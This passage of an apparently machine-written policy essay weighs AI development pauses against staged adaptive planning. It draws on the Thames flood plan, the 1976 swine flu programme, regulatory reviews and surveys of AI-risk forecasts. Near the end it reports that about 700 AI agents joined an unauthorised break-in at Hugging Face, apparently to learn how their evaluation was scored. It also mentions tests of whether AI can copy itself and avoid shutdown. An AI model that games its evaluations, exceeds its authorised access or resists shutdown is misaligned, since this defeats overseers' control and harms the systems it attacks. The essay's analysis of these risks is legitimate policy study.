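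In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and a co-author agree with wolajacy about what is at stake. They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. But they reject the choice between gambling on AI now and never having its benefits, because they think people can take the time to build it safely. So they disagree with wolajacy partly about how likely a halt is to become permanent and partly about how dangerous it is to go ahead.

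A small calculation shows how the two interact. Let p be the chance of catastrophe without a halt, p′ the chance if development resumes after a halt, and q the chance that it never resumes. Ignore the cost of the delay itself, and suppose at first that never having advanced AI would be as bad as the catastrophe. The halt is then worthwhile if

(1 − q)(1 − p′) > 1 − p.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). A halt that lowered this to 40% would be worthwhile if the chance of never restarting were below about 17%. If the halt instead lowered the chance of takeover from 2% to 1%, the chance of never restarting would have to be below about 1%.

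The result also depends heavily on how bad a world without advanced AI would be. Suppose it is only half as bad as the catastrophe. In the 2% case, the halt is worthwhile if the chance of never restarting is below about 2%. In the 50% case, it is worthwhile unless it is certain to be permanent, in which case halting and continuing are equally bad. Grace can therefore be right about underregulation on Christiano's estimate and wrong on a sceptic's. Whether Gardiner's conditions hold also depends on how bad a world without advanced AI would be. Wolajacy regards the worst outcome of a halt as intolerable, so Gardiner's principle wouldn't apply, whereas someone who could accept a long delay, or even a world without superintelligence, might find that all the conditions hold.

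Past restrictions give some idea of how large q might be. In 1974, biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed them under official guidelines within about two years, and the US government later relaxed the guidelines. The government also paused funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous from October 2014 to December 2017. Nuclear power is the discouraging case. After 1978, nobody began building a new reactor in the United States until 2013, although high costs and slower growth in electricity demand contributed as much as regulation.

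The biologists needed laboratories, students and grants to resume their work, and all of these survived the pause. A frontier AI company is more like a reactor builder, because it needs enormous sums from investors who can put their money elsewhere. But demand for AI might hold up much better than demand for new reactors did. A handful of cases can't settle the matter. A list of all the technologies that governments have halted, with the time each took to recover its earlier level of investment, would be much better evidence than either side has offered.

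### Durable pauses and the ability to stop

How easily people can undo a halt also depends on its design. Nautilus interviewed William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, who helped develop a proposal for a "temporary but durable" halt of about ten years on training frontier models. Under the proposal, chip makers would switch from making chips that can train such models to making "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of little practical use for training new ones. The public could keep using today's AI, but a company that wanted to break the rules would struggle to get the equipment.

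This pause's durability makes it hard to break but also makes it a poor staged measure. If researchers showed in the third year that the danger was small, governments could change the rules at once, but manufacturers would need time to produce training chips again. A purely legal halt would be easier to lift but also easier to evade. The choice between them depends on how long chip makers would take to switch back and how much illegal training would go on under the legal halt.

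Christiano sees the ability to stop as something people have to build. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until there is enough security, governance and risk management to "hit the brakes later when it counts". Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. This is an option to stop, as described in earlier sections, and it is worth having even if nobody ever uses it.

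This weakens the case for waiting. Rinehart assumes that governments have the option to act later, whereas Christiano thinks they largely lack it and could lose the chance to acquire it. One could test which view is right before any emergency by finding out whether a government could verify that a company had stopped a large training run, and how long that would take. If it can already do so within days, the early slowdown adds little. If it can't, measures that build government capacity are valuable apart from any slowdown.

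The Breakthrough Journal's writers would start with smaller steps. Their long experience of environmental disputes leads them to expect that new risks will resemble old ones more than people admit, and will require less sweeping measures than either alarmed people or their critics suggest. Steel's efficiency requirement should favor such measures whenever they are strong enough, since they cost less and are less likely to cause a disaster of their own. Those who fear an AI takeover doubt that smaller measures are strong enough, and only evidence about how well particular safeguards work can settle the question.

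Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, combine precaution with real options. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis works poorly for AI rules because the costs and benefits are so uncertain and the harm could be close to existential. They consider several alternatives, including break-even analysis, which works out how likely or how large a harm would have to be to justify a rule. The 2.2% chance of harm above which the safeguard is better than a plain launch is a break-even figure. They conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution but treat regulation as an investment that they can delay, expand, revise or abandon as evidence comes in.

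This is close to the Commission's position in 2000 and has the same weakness. A cautious regulator benefits from these options only by using them, which Gibson and Tang recognise when they call for a willingness to reopen past decisions. Adner and Levinthal found that managers often lack that willingness with failing projects, and the growth-hormone ban shows how long a provisional rule can stay in place. To find out whether governments do better, researchers could count how often scheduled reviews of existing technology laws led to real changes, and check whether those changes both tightened and loosened the rules.

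Legislators can also make a restriction expire on a fixed date unless they renew it. In the US Senate, this would reverse the effect of the 60-vote threshold. An outdated restriction would lapse without a repeal, but 41 senators could block the renewal of one that was still needed.

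## Planning in stages: early steps, triggers and lead times

A staged plan sets out in advance what to monitor and how to respond, whereas an expiry date on a law only establishes when legislators should look at it again. The plan includes signposts, which are quantities people monitor to learn which model of the risk is closer to the truth. It also includes triggers, the values of a signpost at which a planned measure starts or stops. Water engineers have long experience of writing such plans because they build sea defences that must last for generations, and they can't predict how the sea will change.

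### From a list of measures to a plan

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for building a staged plan. Planners set measurable targets and list actions that might meet them. They test each action against many possible futures to find its tipping point, the conditions in which it no longer meets the targets. The date when this happens is the action's "sell-by date", which comes earlier in some futures than in others. Another action then has to take over, so planners can draw the possible sequences as branching routes, like a metro map. They discard sequences that make no sense and keep two to four that suit people with different outlooks.

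Planners turn the map into a plan by choosing signposts and triggers, preparing a response to each trigger, and working out what they must do now. Some of these immediate steps are worth taking only because they keep a later option open. A working plan also needs to make someone responsible for acting when a trigger is reached, which the method's steps don't do.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. They defined success as a century with no floods, no harm to nature, and water shortages no more than once in ten years. In their scenarios the sea rises 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and the Dutch population, then 16 million, falls to 12 million or grows to 24 million. They estimated that the existing policy would be adequate for about 30 years, and that modest improvements would add another ten.

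After that, the Dutch could either let the lake rise with the sea and raise the dikes around it, so that surplus water still drains out by gravity, or hold the lake at its present level and pump the surplus out. Both would prevent floods, but a higher lake also stores more water for droughts. A government that chose pumps while thinking only about floods would lose several of its best options against drought. The map is useful mainly because it shows conflicts like this before the government spends the money.

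Haasnoot and colleagues offer this exercise only as an illustration, with sell-by dates based on expert judgement and preliminary modelling. They also quote an older warning that nobody can prove a planning method works from one plan without running a competing plan in parallel. London has only one flood plan, so its record can show where staging has problems but not how London would have fared with a different approach.

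### When a trigger has to fire

A trigger must fire early enough for the response to be working before the current measure fails. People need time to notice that the signpost has reached the trigger, time to decide, and then the lead time. So:

trigger date ≤ failure date − (detection delay + decision delay + lead time)

Haasnoot and colleagues think a sell-by date needs to be only roughly right, for example 50 years from now on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. That is precise enough for drawing a map, but a planner setting a trigger should count back from the earliest date. If the three delays add up to 30 years, the trigger has to fire within 10 years, rather than the 20 that the average date would allow.

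Suppose a sea wall is adequate until the sea has risen 50 centimetres. Officials check the sea level every five years, need five years to decide, and need 20 years to build a higher wall, so it may take up to 30 years to finish the new wall after the sea reaches the trigger level. One forecaster expects the sea to rise 5 millimetres a year and another expects 10. At the slower rate, the sea rises 15 centimetres in 30 years, so the trigger can be as high as 35 centimetres. At the faster rate, it rises 30 centimetres, so the trigger must be no higher than 20 centimetres.

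| Trigger | If the sea rises 5 mm a year | If it rises 10 mm a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | New wall ready 30 years early | Ready just in time |
| 35 cm | Ready just in time | Ready 15 years late |

The lower trigger could lead the city to build the new wall too early because of a false alarm, and the higher one could leave the city exposed. If each year without an adequate wall costs ten times as much as each year of having the new wall too early, the lower trigger is better when the chance of the faster rise is above 1 in 6.

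A planner can reduce both mistakes by shortening the lead time. If the city buys the land and finishes the design now, it might cut the lead time from 20 years to 12. The latest safe triggers then become 39 and 28 centimetres, and choosing the wrong one would make the wall 22 years early or 11 years late, instead of 30 or 15. The forecasters still disagree as much as before, but their disagreement matters less because the city can respond faster.

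Signposts also fluctuate, which causes a different kind of false alarm. Suppose yearly sea level readings vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. When the true rise is 15 centimetres, a single reading has about a 5% chance of exceeding a 20-centimetre trigger by chance alone. With a five-year average, the probability is well below one in a thousand. But the average reflects the sea level about two years earlier, which adds about two years to the detection delay.

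The planner could instead divide the remaining rise by the current rate and act when the result falls to 30 years. This trigger fires at 35 centimetres if the rise is slow and at 20 if it is fast, so nobody has to settle the forecasters' dispute first. It fires too late if the rise speeds up afterwards, which is a real danger. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports that sea level in the estuary rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 between 1990 and 2018.

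### The Thames Estuary

London's flood defences include 330 kilometres of walls and embankments, and the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that close against storm tides. Engineers designed the barrier in the 1970s to last 60 years. Planning for the period after that began in 2003, because a major change to the defences would take 20 to 30 years, according to GIZ's *Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024). This work led to the Thames Estuary 2100 plan of 2012.

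The plan fixes the heights that the defences must reach, but the dates for raising them can change. The Environment Agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences and the number of people behind them. The agency brings the dates forward if the sea rises faster than expected, and can put them back if it rises more slowly. A much larger change in the projections would lead the agency to consider a different pathway.

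One of the most useful signposts is how often the barrier closes. The walls upstream keep out ordinary high tides, but as the sea rises, more tides would overtop them, so the barrier has to close more often. Frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance. An earlier study, *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, used a limit of 70 closures a year, and the agency now uses an average of 50. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a model that simulates future closures from sea level, storm surges, tidal cycles and river flow. Because of the model's results, the agency moved the deadline for the upstream walls to 2050.

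The agency has good reason to use an average. The barrier closed 75 times in the 2000s and 50 times in the wet winter of 2013–14 alone, according to PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*. A trigger based on one year's closures would have fired that winter, even though the stormy weather was exceptional.

The plan also involves paying to keep options open. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the end of the century, four of which have very similar balances of costs and benefits. The agency is due to choose one by 2040, and until then it needs rights to land for all of them. It has marked out two areas downstream, of four and seven square kilometres, where a new barrier might go. A barrier with locks and a second set of gates costs more and isn't justified under current projections, but the agency expects London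 to need one by 2120 whichever option it picks first.

The agency scheduled its next monitoring review for 2025 and added a summary to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), the plan's home page, on 6 August 2026. That same month, Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, relayed a Financial Times report that senior agency officials think London could need a replacement barrier between 2050 and 2060, rather than in 2070. The gates have closed more often than anticipated and are wearing out faster. The officials put the cost of a replacement at £20 billion or more, compared with earlier public estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion.

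Construction could take up to 30 years. In that case, the government would have to decide between 2020 and 2030 to finish between 2050 and 2060, so the 2040 deadline is at least ten years too late and may have been too late even when the agency set it. If construction takes only 20 years, the government has to decide between 2030 and 2040. Monitoring revealed the problem decades before the expected failure. Whether that was early enough depends on how quickly the government now decides and on who pays, which Rosanes reports is still unsettled.

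Ownership is the plan's other weakness. According to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over the last decade* (2021), the Environment Agency is responsible for just 12% of more than 3,000 defences. Private landowners and others maintain most of the walls upstream of the barrier, and the agency needs them to raise those walls by 2050. Some agency officials doubt that this is feasible because they would have to involve so many landowners. The Financial Times expects the barrier to reach 50 closures a year by 2035, 15 years before the higher walls are due. The agency can change the date in its plan, but it would still depend on other owners to do the work.

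Meanwhile, the population of the plan's area grew by 14% and the number of homes by 17% between 2009 and the 2021 review. London might have grown there anyway, but each new home behind the defences adds to the damage a failure would cause and strengthens the case for a bigger barrier, much as in Collingridge's hedging circle.

### Hedging against climate change

Economists have also used staged plans to work out how much to cut greenhouse gas emissions before anyone knows the climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air.

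*A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change* (Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger, 1992) compared two policies for the following decade. The moderate policy was to save energy, and the aggressive policy added a switch away from fossil fuels. After ten years, society would learn more and choose the cheapest way to keep warming within a limit. The moderate start was cheaper unless the climate turned out to be sensitive and society wanted a strict limit. In that case, an early switch avoided a more abrupt and expensive one later.

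Yohe, Andronova and Schlesinger (2004) asked a similar question in *To Hedge or Not Against an Uncertain Climate Future?*, using a longer delay and a wider range of possible climate sensitivities. In their model, a planner chooses a carbon tax in 2005, learns the true sensitivity in 2035 and then adjusts. Doing nothing for 30 years saves money if the sensitivity is low, but if it is high, the planner has to make very steep cuts and may be unable to meet the strictest limits. The best hedge was a tax of $10 per ton of carbon, rising to about $33 by 2035. They concluded that uncertainty was a reason to act in the near term.

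The general advice to start early and adjust has held up better than the details. In the 1992 study, useful evidence arrives within ten years. But an American panel gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity in 1979, and the IPCC's likely range was still the same in 2001 and 2013. The IPCC narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021, almost 20 years later than the date in the 1992 study, though well before the one in the 2004 model. A planner who had put off all action until the science improved would have waited three decades.

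The proposed tax now looks small. A ton of carbon makes about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide, so the 2004 path implies a price of roughly $5 per ton of carbon dioxide by 2020, before inflation. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that each ton emitted in 2020 did about $190 of damage. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on the cheapest hedge for meeting a limit and the second is an estimate of harm. Still, such a low starting price would be hard to defend today, especially as governments have since adopted stricter limits than many economists expected.

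Most governments did not take even this small first step. By 2025, carbon prices covered a little over a quarter of global emissions, according to the World Bank, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about a quarter higher than in 2005. Both models assume a planner who will make large cuts if the news is bad. Without such a planner, a modest start is less attractive, because much of its value lies in the larger cuts that are supposed to follow.

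The models also left out most of the effect that early spending can have on later costs. German subsidies for solar power in the 2000s looked expensive for the emissions they avoided. But they helped create a mass market, and the price of solar panels fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s as manufacturers, mainly in China, expanded to meet demand. Early purchases of a protective technology can therefore be worth more than the protection they provide at the time, although nobody can be sure beforehand which technologies will become cheap.

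### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that scientists thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Tests showed that it had infected more than 200 others on the base. Weeks later, nobody had found it spreading elsewhere, but scientists could not rule out its return the following winter. Manufacturers needed months to produce vaccine, so the government had to order it in the spring to have it ready by autumn.

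In March, President Ford announced a programme to vaccinate every American against swine flu. Vaccination began on 1 October and stopped on 16 December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often causes paralysis and sometimes kills. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and swine flu never reappeared, according to Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study commissioned by the next health secretary. Federal epidemiologists later counted 532 vaccinated people who had developed the syndrome, of whom 32 died. Some would have fallen ill anyway, and the epidemiologists estimated that the vaccine caused just under one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 cases in all.

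The government could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus reappeared. Russell Alexander, a member of the federal advisory committee on vaccines, suggested this at a March meeting. He told Neustadt and Fineberg that doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into people's bodies, especially when they plan to do it to 200 million people. He also wanted to know what evidence would lead his colleagues to change course. He made these points so mildly that some members barely remembered them.

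Supporters of immediate vaccination replied that flu might spread faster than the government could distribute its stock, and applying the timing rule shows that this was a serious objection. The programme vaccinated about 3.6 million people a week, and at that pace would have needed more than a year to reach 200 million. In 1968 a new flu strain reached the United States in September and peaked around the turn of the year, some 15 weeks later. Immunity takes about two weeks to develop, so if the government had started vaccinating at that pace on the day such a strain arrived, fewer than 50 million people would have been immune by the peak. That might have covered most old and chronically ill people, who are usually at greatest risk, but not the whole country. However, officials and the public would probably have moved faster in a real pandemic.

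Storing the vaccine was therefore a gamble, and officials who feared another 1918 could reasonably have rejected it. They could also have vaccinated people at high risk in October and kept the rest of the vaccine in reserve. But they never set out what would make them choose one course over another. Even after the southern hemisphere's winter passed without an outbreak, which was evidence against a pandemic, the programme still aimed to vaccinate everyone.

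Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for deciding in March both to order the vaccine and to inject it, when only the order was urgent and the decision to inject could have waited until the autumn. They also found that the specialists had been overconfident in theories built on little evidence, that their superiors had not questioned them enough, and that nobody had prepared for reconsidering the decision. The programme also damaged public trust in health authorities, which officials could not restore by stopping the injections.

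The US General Accounting Office, which audited the programme in 1977, recommended setting points at which officials would formally reconsider any programme based on thin evidence. Neustadt and Fineberg begin *Reflections*, their closing chapter, with that advice. They wanted officials to write down their assumptions at the start, since a scheduled review achieves little if nobody remembers what would count as being wrong. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, less than two weeks into the job, had to decide whether to release the unused vaccine, which had become a stockpile with no rule for its use.

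### Rules that come with a review

Legal scholars call a similar approach "planned adaptive regulation". Regulators adopt a rule based on the evidence they have, arrange to collect more, and commit to revising the rule. In *Adaptive Regulation: Instrument Choice for Policy Learning over Time* (2019), the economist Lori Bennear and the law professor Jonathan Wiener distinguish two forms. In the discretionary form, officials review the evidence and decide whether to change the rule. In the automatic form, the rule changes by a formula fixed in advance. Automatic changes don't depend on officials to act, but the formula may respond to an outlier that a person would have ignored.

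Planned revision of rules is more often advocated than practised. McCray, Oye and Petersen looked for US environmental, health and safety programmes that both gathered new knowledge and revised their rules in response, and found few (*Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, 2010). There seems to be no overall count of how often scheduled reviews change rules, but US air pollution limits provide partial evidence. Since 1977 the law has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review them every five years.

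The agency revised its limits for fine particles and soot five times, in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2024, over a period when nine reviews were due. It set the health limits for carbon monoxide in 1971 and has kept them at every review. Reviews can also loosen rules, as happened with the ozone limit in 1979. A review that leaves a rule unchanged may still have worked as intended, if the evidence still supports the rule.

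Lead is a clearer failure. The agency set a limit in 1978 and did not change it for 30 years, although research in the meantime found harm to children at ever lower levels. In 2008 it cut the limit to a tenth of the old one, but only after campaigners had sued over the missed reviews and a court had imposed a deadline. The five-year review requirement was useful because it gave the campaigners a missed deadline to sue over. But a review date that nobody outside the agency can enforce is easy to miss when staff are busy or the likely answer is unwelcome.

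Provisional measures also tend to last because someone usually benefits from leaving the question open. The European hormone ban is one example, and provisional permissions last for the same reason. In 1970 the US Food and Drug Administration stopped treating brominated vegetable oil, a soft-drink additive, as generally recognised as safe. It provisionally allowed limited use while researchers studied the additive further, and withdrew that permission only in 2024. Drink makers could sell their products throughout, so they had little reason to hurry the research. Regulators could instead make a provisional permission lapse unless the company completes an agreed study by a set date. A government that imposes a provisional ban should have to pay for the study and publish the result.

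A plan should also name one office to act on each trigger, and give it the money and legal power to start the response without asking again. If the plan says only that "action" will follow when a signpost reaches some value, each body involved can wait for another to act. On the Thames, naming an office would mean settling before 2035 who pays for each stretch of wall and what happens if its owner refuses. An office with that much authority can also act on a false alarm, so it should begin with steps it can reverse.

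Even reviews held on schedule may be too slow for some harms. Suppose a danger becomes visible two years before it becomes irreversible, and the response takes one year to work. Officials then have to notice the danger in the first year. If they review every five years, they have a 1 in 5 chance of doing so, even if they decide at once. If they review every year, they will always be in time, though only just. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends handling extreme outcomes separately from routine updating. Regulators should specify in advance which extremes worry them and use scenarios to imagine how each might unfold. They can then monitor the fastest dangers continuously and put safeguards in place beforehand against any that would leave no time to respond.

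## Whether evidence about AI risk will arrive in time

Planners on the Thames can set triggers because they can measure the sea level and broadly agree on what a rise would mean. There is no comparable measure of the danger from advanced AI. Informed people's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe this century differ by a factor of more than 100, and researchers who looked for evidence that would narrow the disagreement found very little.

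### Two attempts to reach agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and 80 "superforecasters", who had an unusually good record on questions that resolve within about two years. They made forecasts, read one another's reasons and revised their answers. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

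The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that by the end of the study, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Specialists in AI gave it about a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave it 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, and some later blamed the format, in which a reply to a written comment could take more than a week. The groups also differed in their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. About 42% of the specialists had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

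The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and closer discussion. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but their forecasts changed little. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or a collapse of civilisation) fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute these changes to the debate.

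In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the forecasters' main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would change their forecasts the most and would usually have an answer by 2030. One of the best would close the gap between the two sides by only about 5%, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. In the launch example, if forecasters who say 1% and 20% each moved the same distance and closed 5% of the gap, they would then say about 1.5% and 19.5%, so one would still want to launch and the other to wait. A much better question may not exist, because people who expected a single answer to settle the matter would already disagree less.

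The two sides also wanted different evidence. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but expected real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities to shift their views. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. If none did, the worried side would lower its estimate somewhat, because AI would have advanced for several more years without such a finding. A positive finding could widen the gap. If it moved the sceptics from 0.12% to 0.5% and the worried side from 20% to 22%, the sceptics' estimate would roughly quadruple, but the gap would grow from 19.88 to 21.5 percentage points.

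Much of the disagreement is about speed. Sceptical and worried participants both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also gave similar odds, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. A sceptic can therefore expect centuries of evidence before the gravest danger, while someone who expects the change by 2045 has less than 20 years left, so the two sides are unlikely to agree to wait for evidence.

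### Surveys of 2025 and 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and between rounds the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. Their average estimate for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, or 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

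But the survey defines a catastrophe broadly, as any outcome that kills more than a million people, causes more than $100 billion in financial losses, or does comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI already came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, about a fifth of the financial threshold. The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, and people who study a risk may worry about it more than others do. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes are, especially for risks with few precedents, such as AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

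The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a much stricter definition, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute put this question to its standing panel of experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In September it put a similar question to four leading AI models, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes. The median answers were:

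| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

"Rapid" means that by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The models' forecasts for 2050 also differed, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

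Some people who have worked at the leading AI companies give far higher figures. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two while questioning such predictions. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The expert panel's 0.3% is for a less extreme outcome over a slightly longer period, which should make it higher, so differences in wording can't explain the gap.

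Estimates of AI risk differ partly because surveys ask different people. In 2023, the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to a similar question beforehand. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that asking the same people repeatedly, as the institute's panel does, may help to separate real changes of opinion from noise.

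### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but no past events are similar enough to an AI catastrophe to be used this way. There is also no theory of AI comparable to the physics astronomers use to predict an asteroid's path. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of judgements that reasonable people can reject.

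They add that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that someone can judge how likely rare disasters are. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a long list of possible disasters a 1% chance, another gives each 0.1%, and none of them happens. The list would need about 330 entries before the record favoured the second forecaster by 20 to 1.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate on the 38 short-term questions resolved by mid-2025. Their records so far therefore give no reason to prefer one group's forecasts for 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that the questions resolving in 2030 will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the long run. Those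 questions will hardly test the forecasts of extinction themselves, since nearly everyone gave extinction by 2030 a very low chance.

Wording can also change the answers. In a public survey connected with the tournament, people who stated the risk of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. One of the institute's staff expected a much smaller effect on specialists and superforecasters. That is plausible, but the tournament did not test it.

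One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments can't avoid acting as if they had a probability. In the launch example, a planner who cares about average payoffs and launches without the safeguard is implicitly treating the chance of harm as below 2.2%. This is right, but it doesn't make the number any more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor do favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, much as robust decision making does. Their objection is strongest against costly measures that are worthwhile only if the risk is high.

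Another reply is to acknowledge the ignorance by giving a range of probabilities. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* imagines a die with a star on one side and three other sides that may or may not have one. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6, and giving both figures is more honest than picking one in between. For AI risk, the range might run from well below 1% to above 50%, and a planner would still need a rule for choosing within it.

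Better forecasters may eventually help. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's standard test, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But planners need answers to conditional questions, such as what would happen if a government adopted one policy instead of another. About a year earlier, the institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and researchers don't yet know how much it has improved since.

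### Tests, incidents and outside assessments

Planners can also look for direct evidence of danger. The earliest comes from tests of what AI models can do, which evaluators can run before anyone is harmed. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. The median respondent did not expect models to match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers then ran the comparison and found that models already matched them.

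A planner who relied on the forecasts would have started looking years too late, so running such tests on a regular schedule is safer. But the specialists' estimate of 1.5% was still a judgement, because the test measured what models could do and not how often someone would use them to start an epidemic.

Scores on general benchmarks are weaker evidence of danger. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also predicted higher benchmark scores for 2025, so the scores can help show who is right about timing. But people who agree about when powerful AI will arrive can still disagree about whether it will be dangerous. The 2023 collaboration found that learning about progress in many capabilities would do little to settle that disagreement.

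Incidents show what AI systems do outside a test, but people can interpret the same incident differently. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation they were taking was scored. That motive is compatible with a worried reader's view that a large number of agents worked together on an unauthorised attack, and with a sceptic's view that software was chasing a high score in a badly secured test.

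A disaster large enough to convince almost everyone may come late. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If such an event happens, both groups gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. For the experts, that implies very roughly a 15% chance of an event by 2031 and 31% by 2035. If a law takes three years to pass and take effect, evidence would have to arrive by 2027 to prevent a catastrophe in 2030. Someone who fears a catastrophe this decade therefore can't count on a smaller disaster coming first, though it is reasonable to expect one if the danger lies after 2050.

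Outside assessors can see evidence that companies don't publish. In November 2026 METR reported, after examining Anthropic's internal data, that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The redactions may be justified, but they leave outsiders relying on METR's word.

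People who trust METR can still disagree about what faster progress means. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers, who were divided over whether AI could set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement and how dangerous that would be. Klainerman argues that earlier systems that improve themselves or discover new algorithms do not by themselves demonstrate self-sustaining acceleration. METR's report is stronger evidence of acceleration than those systems because it concerns a leading company's actual rate of progress, but it doesn't show that the resulting models will be hard to control.

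### Who changed their minds after the summer of 2026

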